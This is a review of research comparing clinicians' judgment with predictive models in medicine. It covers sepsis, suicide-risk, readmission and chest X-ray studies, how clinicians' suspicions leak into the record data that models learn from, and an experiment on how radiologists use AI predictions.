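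*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* includes a test in which the right answers came from blood tests rather than radiologists' opinions. Guo and colleagues trained five image models on 12,228 chest X-rays to predict the results of two blood tests that can reveal heart trouble. They then measured how well someone could predict those results from a model's output, the radiologist's written report, or both. For all five models, using both gave better predictions than using either alone.

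The radiologists' reports may add information here partly because of context. Radiologists in ordinary practice usually know why a colleague ordered the scan, and they may have earlier scans for comparison. But they may also have read the image better than the models did. Giving the models the same referral notes and earlier scans would help to separate these two explanations.

### Adding a clinician's forecast to a score

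*Man vs. Machine* describes a survey in which 106 clinicians at a city hospital predicted, for 1,183 hospital stays, whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The clinicians' predictions and those of a model based on the patients' records each had an AUC of 0.66. A formula that combined the two had an AUC of 0.70.

The clinicians and the model made different mistakes. About 246 of the stays led to a readmission. The clinicians predicted about 108 of those and gave about 197 false alarms, while the model predicted 185 and gave 479 false alarms. The combined formula predicted 161 and gave 312 false alarms. Part of this difference reflects the cutoff each used to separate low from high risk, but the cutoff can't explain the rise in AUC, which doesn't depend on it.

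The improvement may have come from clinicians knowing which patients had nobody at home to look after them, but it could also occur without such knowledge. If two people read the same chart and each makes a few careless mistakes, the average of their forecasts will usually be better than either forecast. A higher AUC for the combination therefore shows that the clinicians' forecasts were useful, but not that they drew on information the model lacked. Pairing patients with identical inputs, as in the bleeding study, is a stricter test.

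At primary care clinics in Oregon, a commercial model rated each patient's risk of visiting an emergency department or entering the hospital within a year, on a scale from 0 to 4. Clinicians could raise or lower the rating by one point. They reviewed the ratings of 47,940 patients and left 86% unchanged. Over the following year, the clinicians' final ratings predicted emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths better than the model's original ratings did. Among Black patients, who made up only 3% of the total, the differences could have been due to chance.

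The clinics' simplest figures are hard to interpret. Of the patients whose ratings clinicians raised, 32% had at least one of the three bad outcomes, but so did 26% of those whose ratings they lowered. Even the 26% is higher than the rate among all patients (at most about 22%), probably because clinicians mainly lowered ratings that were high to begin with, as a rating of zero can't be lowered. A fair test would compare patients whose ratings were raised or lowered with others who started with the same rating.

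These clinicians were judging their own patients. The nine who were interviewed about what they had considered mentioned the severity of a patient's illness, her mental health, how well she managed her own care, her support from other people, and whether extra help would benefit her. Only illness severity and mental health appear in the record in a form that a model could easily use.

Yet the clinicians were also more likely to raise the ratings of patients with poorly controlled diabetes, signs of heart failure, a positive screen for depression or many medications. The record contained all of this, but the commercial model relied mainly on insurance, past visits and 12 diagnoses. A model with more inputs could have made some of the clinicians' corrections. In the interviews, clinicians said they had sometimes raised a rating to get a patient more help, whatever they thought of her risk.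 Those changes were reasonable uses of human review, but they weren't predictions, and they probably made the corrected ratings look less accurate.

### Suicide attempts

Studies of suicide prediction have separated the clinician's judgment from other sources of information more carefully, though some only compare accuracy. *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (Tran, Luo and colleagues, 2014) followed 7,399 patients for 180 days and found that a model based on records outperformed clinicians who had used an 18-point checklist. That comparison doesn't show whether the clinicians' ratings could have improved the model's predictions.

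Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, measured what each source adds to the others. They studied 1,818 patients who had come to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in psychiatric distress. The clinician treating each patient estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months, and also noted whether the patient had recently had suicidal thoughts or made an attempt. The patient spent about 25 minutes answering questions on a tablet and doing two short reaction-time tests. A separate program computed a risk score from the patient's earlier records, leaving out the current visit. The researchers then built prediction models from each source and from every combination:

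| Source of the prediction | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's own answers and clinician | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Patient's own answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Adding the clinician's assessment to the records raised the model's AUC by 0.04 at one month, but by only 0.01 if the model already had the patient's own answers. At six months, it raised the AUC by 0.02, but not if the model had those answers. So it seems that the patients could report most of what the clinicians knew beyond the records. The questionnaire could be short. A model with the records and only 20 questionnaire items had an AUC of 0.77 at one month and 0.78 at six.

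The study could easily have missed a modest contribution by the clinicians because its figures are imprecise. Each has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05, and the final test included only about 40 patients who attempted suicide within a month.

The study's design may also have favored the questionnaire. The researchers learned of some attempts from medical records and of others from follow-up surveys. Patients who are willing to report suicidal thoughts on a tablet may also be more willing to report an attempt in a survey, which would make the questionnaire look more predictive than it is. Only 61% of the patients completed the one-month survey, though the researchers adjusted for those who did not.

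Nock and colleagues describe the clinicians' assessments as not much better than chance. That seems too harsh for the one-month forecasts, whose AUC of 0.67 was close to the 0.71 for predictions from the records. The comparison still reflects poorly on the clinicians, because they could have read the same records. Nock and colleagues suggest that nobody in a busy emergency department has time to combine so much history accurately. They also cite earlier research in which patients often disclosed more to a computer than to a clinician.

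A questionnaire only works for patients who can answer it, and the study left out people who were severely psychotic, intoxicated or otherwise too unwell to take part. Research assistants approached 2,532 patients, and 193 of them could not enroll because of their psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians may have the most to add about such patients, because they can still observe them and talk to their families.

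A much larger study, *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022), covered 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. As part of routine care, a nurse at each visit asked questions, usually face to face, from the Columbia scale, which has six items about wishing to be dead, suicidal thoughts, plans and past behavior. The Vanderbilt risk score ran in the background, hidden from staff. The researchers compared the score, the answers and several ways of combining them. The combination below based its prediction on the answers if a patient reported any suicidal thoughts or behavior, and on the score otherwise.

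| Source of the prediction | AUC at 7 days | AUC at 30 days | AUC at 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score from records | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Answers to the questions | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The answers were most useful for predicting attempts in the following week, and their advantage over the score had almost disappeared after six months. One would expect this if the answers describe how a patient feels now and the record describes her history.

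The high combined AUC exaggerates the practical benefit of using both the score and the answers. Most patients answered no to every question, so the answers could hardly distinguish between them, while the score could still rank them. That raises the AUC, but a clinic that can follow up only a few people mainly needs to identify the patients at highest risk. When the researchers flagged roughly the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, the score alone caught 17% of the suicide attempts that followed within 30 days. Combining it with the answers caught between 70% and 76%, but the answers alone caught 73%, so the score added little or nothing to them.

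Even in this group, only about one flag in 40 was followed by a recorded attempt. Attempts were rare, with 205 within 30 days of all 120,398 visits.

The nurses in the study by Wilimitis and colleagues were reading out standard questions, which a tablet could also do, although the researchers present their result as a combination of clinician assessment and machine learning. The nurses could also write comments, where something like Ruth's habit of joking about death might appear, but the analysis used only whether a nurse had written a comment, not what it said.

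The patients' answers are context, because the risk score was calculated without them. But getting them doesn't require clinical judgment or knowing the patient, so they are weak evidence that a clinician should review each score. A hospital could ask every patient the questions and give the answers to the model. Neither study tested what a doctor learns about someone over ten years. The clinicians in Nock and colleagues' study were emergency staff, and many had probably never met the patient before.

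### Outcomes that nobody saw

These studies all compare a judgment with what happened to the patient, which is sometimes unknown. Suppose 200 patients come to an emergency department with the same recorded data. The doctor tests the 100 who look ill, and 20 of them are having a heart attack. Two of the 100 she doesn't test are also having one. A model trained only on the test results will assign a 20% risk to every patient with these data. It will therefore predict 20 heart attacks in the untested group, and the doctor will seem to have missed 20 when she missed two. She will look negligent because the data don't record how ill each patient looked, which is how she decided whom to test.

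Doctors' choices about whom to test determine which patients have a known outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any attempt to judge doctors against a model trained on the patients they chose to test.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examines how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a model to find patients whose predicted risk did not match the doctor's decision, then looked at what happened to them. If doctors had good reasons not to test patients with a high predicted risk, those patients should have been fine, but many were not, and some died. Doctors also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test.

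Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this result by comparing hospital shifts that test many patients with shifts that test few. Patients don't choose which shift they arrive on, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. High-risk patients did better on the shifts that tested more, which again suggests that decisions not to test such patients were mistakes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

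This is compatible with the bleeding study, because a doctor may see correctly which of two similar patients looks worse and still misjudge what the rest of their records imply. In the heart attack study, though, doctors did harm when they departed from the model, even though they had information it lacked. A hospital that let doctors overrule such a model whenever they disagreed would bring back many of the same errors.

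Treatment can also make a correct judgment look wrong, even when researchers know what happened to every patient. If Dr Lund decides that Ruth is in danger and prevents a suicide attempt by ringing her that evening, his judgment will count as a false alarm because she came to no harm.

Several of the studies probably underestimate clinicians for this reason. In Oregon, the corrected ratings helped decide which patients got a care manager, whose job was to keep them out of the hospital. At Vanderbilt, the software recommended action when the nurses' questions drew worrying answers, while the risk score ran silently and did not affect care. In Nock and colleagues' study, clinicians estimated the likelihood of an attempt without treatment, but the researchers compared those estimates with outcomes for patients the hospital was treating.

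## Clinicians' judgement inside the data that models learn from

A model's information often includes clinicians' judgement, because much of a patient's record consists of things that clinicians decided to do. Comparisons between a clinician and a model usually still treat the two as separate sources of information. If Dr Lund is worried about Ruth and sends her to the hospital for an assessment, the visit enters her record, and the Vanderbilt score, which counts visits, may go up even though nobody entered his worry into the software.

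### How a suspicion enters the record

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give an example from the emergency department. A patient arrives with chest pain, and her doctor suspects a heart attack. He orders a troponin test, which checks the blood for signs of damage to the heart muscle, and the order enters her record. In the model's training data, patients with a troponin order had heart attacks more often than patients without one. The model therefore raises her estimated risk, possibly before the laboratory has run the test.

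The order shows what the doctor suspects about the patient's condition, and the test result can contradict that suspicion. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out the disease he was worried about, while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because he ordered the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to examine whether having a laboratory test, regardless of the result, was related to being alive three years later. For 233 of 272 tests it was, even after they adjusted for age, sex and race. Patients who had been tested were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests, such as the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups, they were more likely to.

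The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped predict it. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., survival was 93.0% if the count was abnormally low and 91.4% if it was abnormally high. When a normal count came less than a day after the previous one, survival was only 78.9%, presumably because doctors seldom repeat the test that soon unless they think the patient is ill.

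Part of the link between the hour of a test and survival has little to do with clinicians' worry. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A test at 4 a.m. may therefore show only that the patient was staying in the hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained part of the link, but not all of it. They also deliberately used very simple models, each based on a single kind of test. In a model that included the patient's diagnoses and medications, the timing of one test would probably add much less.

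### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using clinicians' actions, drawn from billing records for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The records listed what each patient was charged for on the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two troponin tests or an aspirin tablet, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers also gave the model basic facts about the patient and the admission, then compared it with published models that had used full records from two hospitals.

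| Outcome | AUC from billing records | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |

According to Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the paper*, the billing model had about 120 pieces of information per patient and the full-record models had about 217,000. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", and that a model should exceed that accuracy before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

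In predicting death, the billing model ranked 11 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly and the full-record model five, so the full records removed more than half of the errors. But the billing model was at a disadvantage because its data stopped at midnight. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., it had half an hour of charges.

A bigger problem is that a version of the billing model without any charges, using only facts such as age, type of insurance and whether the admission was an emergency, already achieved most of the accuracy of the full-record models. Charges can also reflect test results as well as doctors' suspicions, as when a doctor gives a drug because a test came back positive. The study therefore shows that a model can predict well without seeing any measurements of the patient, but not how much the full-record models depended on doctors' suspicions.

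### Sepsis before anyone has acted

A more direct test uses only the predictions a model made before clinicians acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, built the model to warn of sepsis, and the model's inputs included whether the patient was receiving antibiotics.

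The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues treated four kinds of order as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (tests for bacteria) and lactate (a blood test used to judge how severe sepsis is). In 85% of sepsis stays, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then judged the model by the highest score it gave each patient up to a certain point.

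| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the Epic model did no better than chance. It may have been copying them, but predicting sepsis early is also harder, because the patient is less ill and the record contains less. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the same two points, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. By this comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened anyway.

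The figure of 0.47 may also be too low. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and many patients without sepsis had far more time to reach a high one.

Even an accurate prediction that a patient will meet the formal criteria for sepsis may come too late to help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them seven hours before the patient met the criteria for Sepsis-3, a definition that many researchers use.

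The definition of sepsis used to label the data depends on what clinicians do. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied Sepsis-3 by counting an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns to predict what doctors will do as well as whose organs will fail. If nobody suspects a patient's infection, she will be labelled as not having sepsis, however ill she is.

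### The newer sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the first. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. It outperformed the first version in all four systems, so the 2024 finding shouldn't be applied to the current model.

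At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. When it was right, it was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system. But staff were receiving its alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture that he would have ordered ten minutes later anyway, the data would show the model ahead of him.

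Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. More than two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

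When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the order for cultures or antibiotics, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. This is weak evidence that the predictions are independent of clinicians, because the study dated the start of Sepsis-3 from those same cultures or antibiotics, so the cutoff can have removed very little. The study did not use lactate to date the start, and when it counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of that drop may come from a change in which patients were compared, since a measure of how many flagged patients really have sepsis improved at the same time.

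The second version still uses medications, procedures and nurses' assessments. It can evidently rank patients before doctors show the most obvious signs of suspicion, but a worried nurse may have started checking a patient more often hours before anyone ordered a culture.

### Using nurses' worry on purpose

A model that detects one clinician's worry can be useful if it alerts another clinician. Nurses often notice that a patient has turned pale or become slightly confused before her vital signs change. They may write a comment in the record, but according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at those comments. With a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or put a colored sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way.

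CONCERN, an early warning system developed by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, tries to make up for this. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* explains that nurses who are concerned about a patient "change how they measure the patient". CONCERN looks for such changes, including in how often and when nurses make assessments, and turns them into a risk score that it updates every hour for the whole care team. The model can therefore pick up a nurse's worry even if she never put it into words, but a doctor still has to ask her the reason for it.

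A year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients compared CONCERN with usual care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the system shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. AMIA, an American medical informatics association, reports that it reduced the risk of death by 35.6%.

That is a very large effect for a warning score, and it needs to be confirmed in a second trial at other hospitals before anyone counts on a benefit of that size. The researchers randomized groups of patients rather than individuals. Patients in the same group tend to share staff and routines, so the 60,000 patients provide less evidence than if each had been randomized separately. The trial also tested the whole arrangement, including how staff responded to the score, so it can't separate the benefit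 of the nurses' signals from the benefit of giving a team any hourly score to act on.

The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes that the system was meant to reduce. But Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to be transferred to intensive care. Fewer of them died, so the most likely explanation is that staff moved patients there in time to save them. If so, the number of transfers was a poor measure of harm.

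### Hearing one's own suspicion back

Suppose a doctor orders a culture and a lactate test because her patient looks gray, and the sepsis score then goes up because of the orders. She may think the software has found the same danger independently. Nobody entered the patient's color, so it is still context, but the score already reflects some of its effect. If she raises the estimate further because he looks gray, she is counting his color twice, as Dr Lund did with Ruth's bereavement.

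Whether a score adds anything therefore depends on who reads it. A doctor who hasn't seen the patient since morning may learn something from a high CONCERN score. The nurse whose extra checks produced the score learns nothing new about the patient from it, though she may learn that her checks look unusual. If she takes the score as confirmation and checks even more often, she could raise it further.

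The same overlap makes audits of past decisions harder to interpret. When a model is trained on orders, part of its accuracy comes from the judgment of the clinicians who placed them. If a clinician's own forecast then adds little accuracy, that may be because the record already reflected much of what she thought. This is less of a problem in the study of bleeding patients, because the score it used consists mostly of measurements and symptoms. The suicide study at Massachusetts General Hospital left the current visit out of the records, so its risk score couldn't include anything clinicians did that day.

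### If clinicians wait for the model

A model trained on the records of clinicians who acted on their own suspicions depends on clinicians continuing to do so. If a doctor waits for a high score before ordering a lactate test, but the score would rise only after she ordered it, neither she nor the model will flag the patient. In Kamran and colleagues' study, the first sepsis model caught 38% of cases before patients met the criteria, but only 20% before clinicians had acted. If clinicians waited, the model wouldn't necessarily miss all the cases that make up the difference, because patients' worsening vital signs would eventually raise their scores, but treatment would be delayed.

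More testing could weaken a model too. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that an unexpectedly high score may lead a clinician to order tests she would not otherwise have ordered, so that orders no longer mean what they did in the model's training data. If a hospital began to measure lactate in every patient with a fever, for example, the order would no longer distinguish the patients a doctor was worried about. The researchers suggest that differences in doctors' habits may also explain why models need retraining when they move to another hospital.

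CONCERN is especially vulnerable to such changes because it depends on nurses choosing when to check a patient. AMIA links the system to its campaign to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. Cutting duplicate forms would probably do no harm. But if a hospital replaced nurses' checks with a device that took the same measurements every 15 minutes, the timing of the measurements would no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about.

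## Experiments that give or withhold patient information

Researchers can't cleanly separate what clinicians know from the information a model has by using hospital records, because clinicians' suspicions leave traces in the data the model uses. In an experiment, researchers can present the same patient to different clinicians, give only some of them a particular fact, and compare their answers.

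### Chest X-rays with and without the history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with chest X-rays. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and showed them X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system.

The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, the image with the patient's history, the image with AI predictions, and the image with both. The history consisted of the vital signs, the laboratory results and the treating doctor's note on why she wanted the X-ray. The predictions came from CheXpert, an AI model that uses only the image to estimate how likely various findings are.

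A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. If she has no cough, blood becomes more likely, and so does cancer. CheXpert had no access to information about the cough.

The researchers ran the experiment in three versions, in case radiologists remembered patients or improved with practice. In the largest, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 assessed each of their 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The results were similar in all three versions.

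For each possible finding, each participating radiologist gave a probability and, unless she had ruled it out, said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, who had both the image and the history, set the standard for comparison. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The researchers measured how far each participant's probability was from that standard, so a radiologist who said 70% for a finding that was present had a deviation of 0.30. The main results cover two broad findings, cloudiness in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

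| What the radiologist had besides the image | Average deviation from the standard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 |
| History | 0.217 |
| AI predictions | 0.229 |
| Both | 0.221 |

Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced the deviation by 4.0%. Showing them the AI's predictions made no significant difference, although the AI, CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did bring the radiologists' own about 18% closer to them. An optimal formula for combining each radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have had an AUC of 0.88.

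### How much the history added

On average, the history moved a radiologist's estimate about one percentage point closer to the experts' answer. That could mean a slight improvement in every reading, or a correction of 90 points in one reading out of a hundred, which would matter a great deal to that patient.

The benefit also depends on how the researchers score the readings. They repeated the analysis in several ways, and an effect less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance:

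| How the readings were scored | Effect of the history | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Against the experts, who saw the history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| Against other participants who saw the history | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Against other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Only on cases where the experts' answer was clear | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| After rescaling radiologists' estimates to fit the standard | −0.002 | 0.003 |

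Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to such changes. That is fair for the finding that the AI did not help, since its benefit never exceeded 0.006 under these alternatives. But the benefit of the history disappears or becomes uncertain in three of the five rows.

The most awkward row is the one in which nobody who set the standard had seen the history. When the experts who set the standard have read about a patient's cough, they tend to agree with a radiologist who has also read about it, whether or not the cough led them to the right answer. So the history may have made the radiologists agree with the experts more often without making them more accurate. But a standard set by people who saw only the image can hide a real benefit of the history. If the history reveals a real pneumonia that is hard to see, a radiologist who uses it will seem wrong.

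Settling this would require evidence other than opinion, such as the blood tests in the heart study described earlier. Agarwal and colleagues point out that many chest findings have no definitive test, and that relying on follow-up tests would bring back the selective labels problem.

The last row raises a different doubt. Rescaling corrects a radiologist's tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, but it doesn't change how she ranks her patients for a given finding. If the history's benefit mostly disappears after rescaling, the history may have changed how high radiologists set their estimates more than it helped them tell which patients had the finding. The rescaling is rough, though, because most radiologists assessed only 60 patients.

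The experiment withheld context that was easy to supply, because the doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results were all in the hospital's records. The researchers explain that such data are hard to obtain for training, partly because privacy rules require someone to check the text by hand. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a hospital could give a newer model the history along with the image. The 4% therefore reflects the value of giving the model existing records more than the value of anything only a person could know.

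The experiment may still understate how much a good history helps. Some of the treating doctors' notes contained no clinical information, while others named the disease the doctor suspected and so gave the radiologist the doctor's judgment as well. The radiologists also had no earlier X-rays for comparison and had never met the patients, so the experiment did not test the kind of knowledge Dr Lund gained from ten years with Ruth.

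The ideal combination raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.88, but it used estimates from radiologists who had the patient's history. The increase could therefore come from both the history and the radiologists' reading of the image, which may differ from CheXpert's. Since the history improved the radiologists' estimates only slightly, most of the increase probably came from having a second reader for the same image. Repeating the calculation with radiologists who saw only the X-ray would test this.

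### Why the AI's predictions did not help

The AI's predictions made no difference on average because they improved some readings and worsened others. They brought radiologists' assessments closer to the experts' when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability, but moved them further away when the probability was in the middle of the range. Extra information should not make someone who weighs it correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been using the predictions badly.

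Agarwal and colleagues tested for two mistakes. One is automation neglect, which means giving a machine's output less weight than it deserves. The other is double counting, which is a risk here because the AI's prediction comes from the image the radiologist has just read. They described how a radiologist reaches her final estimate with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(her own odds)

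Someone who gives full weight to both the AI's prediction and their own judgment would have b and d equal to 1. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they gave much less weight to the AI than to themselves. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, and the AI's prediction ought to triple the odds. Her estimate should rise to 43%, but with a b of 0.26 and her own odds left unchanged, it rises only to 25%.

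If automation neglect had been the radiologists' only error, the AI would still have helped them, because they would have adjusted their assessments in the right direction, though not by enough. Double counting, however, can lead them to adjust in the wrong direction.

Say that 15% of patients have a cloudy lung, and that the AI gives this patient 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding, because it is twice the usual rate. But the radiologist has already seen the faint patch that the AI is reacting to, and has put the chance at 40%. Suppose that when she says 40% and the AI says 30%, the finding is present 35% of the time. The AI's prediction should then lower her estimate slightly. If she treats it as separate evidence, she raises her estimate to about 46%, even though she gives the AI only a quarter of its proper weight. (Apart from the value of b, these figures are invented.)

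The radiologists behaved like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it led them to raise their estimates on average, while the best use of both sources would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by what double counting should do to them:

| What double counting should do | Share of readings | Effect of the AI on the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
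| Move her the right way, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Move her the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the fitted formula predicts an improvement of only 0.018 in the top row, about a fifth of the observed improvement. The formula explains the direction of the radiologists' mistakes better than their size.

Another possible cause is that the radiologists misunderstood the AI's numbers. In the largest version of the experiment, CheXpert's predictions averaged about 31%, while the experts judged each of the two main findings to be present in only 13% to 16% of cases. If the 31% refers to the same two findings, the predictions were about twice as high as they should have been. A radiologist who believed a prediction of 40% would then overestimate the chance that the finding was present, even if she didn't double-count any information. Agarwal and colleagues leave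 open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the predictions meant.

The radiologists' preparation may not have been enough to correct such an idea. It included the AI's overall performance and fifty example patients, but the paper says the examples showed the X-ray and the AI's output, and doesn't mention whether they also showed the right answer. Open distrust doesn't seem to have been the problem, since only 16% of participants said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy didn't help either.

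### Giving each X-ray to one reader

Because radiologists used the AI's predictions so badly, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital should show them the predictions at all. The hospital could instead use the AI's prediction to decide whether each X-ray is read by the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction.

The researchers calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI when checking for cloudiness in the lungs. They assumed that a radiologist's reading cost $10 and the AI's cost nothing. They counted a false alarm as half as harmful as a missed finding, a ratio they estimated from the radiologists' recommendations. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the best policy sends more cases to radiologists, but never more than 51%. In most of those cases,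 the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction.

The policy that made the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 a patient compared with having a radiologist read everything. Showing radiologists the predictions saved nothing, because it made them about 4% slower.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a growing share of cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together as the cost of a missed finding rose above $100. Even if a missed finding cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would not change the decision in those cases. So the recommendation to keep the two apart follows from the mistakes radiologists made in this experiment, and training that corrected those mistakes would remove much of the reason for it.

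It also depends on the AI being better than most radiologists, and whether it is depends on the standard used to score them. When the researchers scored everyone against the pooled opinions of other participants instead of the experts at Mount Sinai, CheXpert outperformed only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. Pooled opinions probably favor the radiologists, who may share habits that the experts lack. Still, a hospital that trusted this standard would presumably leave fewer cases to the AI.

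A more basic problem is that the policy sorts patients by the AI's prediction alone. If CheXpert predicts with high confidence that a patient's lungs are clear, nobody reads her history, however alarming it is. This does little harm on average, since the AI did better than radiologists on such cases even when they could see its prediction. But context matters most for patients whose history contradicts their X-ray, and the policy cannot identify them. The researchers also warn that radiologists might read X-rays differently if they knew they were receiving only the harder cases.

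### The same fact for clinicians and GPT-4

CheXpert never received the history, so the experiment can't show what a model would have done with it. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (2024), Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues gave clinicians and the language model GPT-4 the same extra fact.

The researchers worked at Brightside Health, an American company that treats mental illness online. The company asks new patients, "In your own words, what are you feeling or experiencing?" They usually answer in fifty or sixty words. The study used answers from 140 patients who reported suicidal thoughts with a specific plan when they joined, 120 who first did so later in treatment, and 200 who never reported suicidal thoughts.

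Six senior psychiatrists and psychologists read each answer and predicted whether the patient would report a plan. They then learned whether the patient had attempted suicide before and predicted again. GPT-4 did the same task, with the attempt history added as a sentence at the end of the patient's text. The results below are for patients who had a plan when they joined. Precision is the share of flagged patients who reported a plan.

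| Who predicted, and from what | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, text only | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Clinicians, text and attempt history | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4, text only | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, text and attempt history | 0.59 as published, probably about 0.8 | 0.54 |

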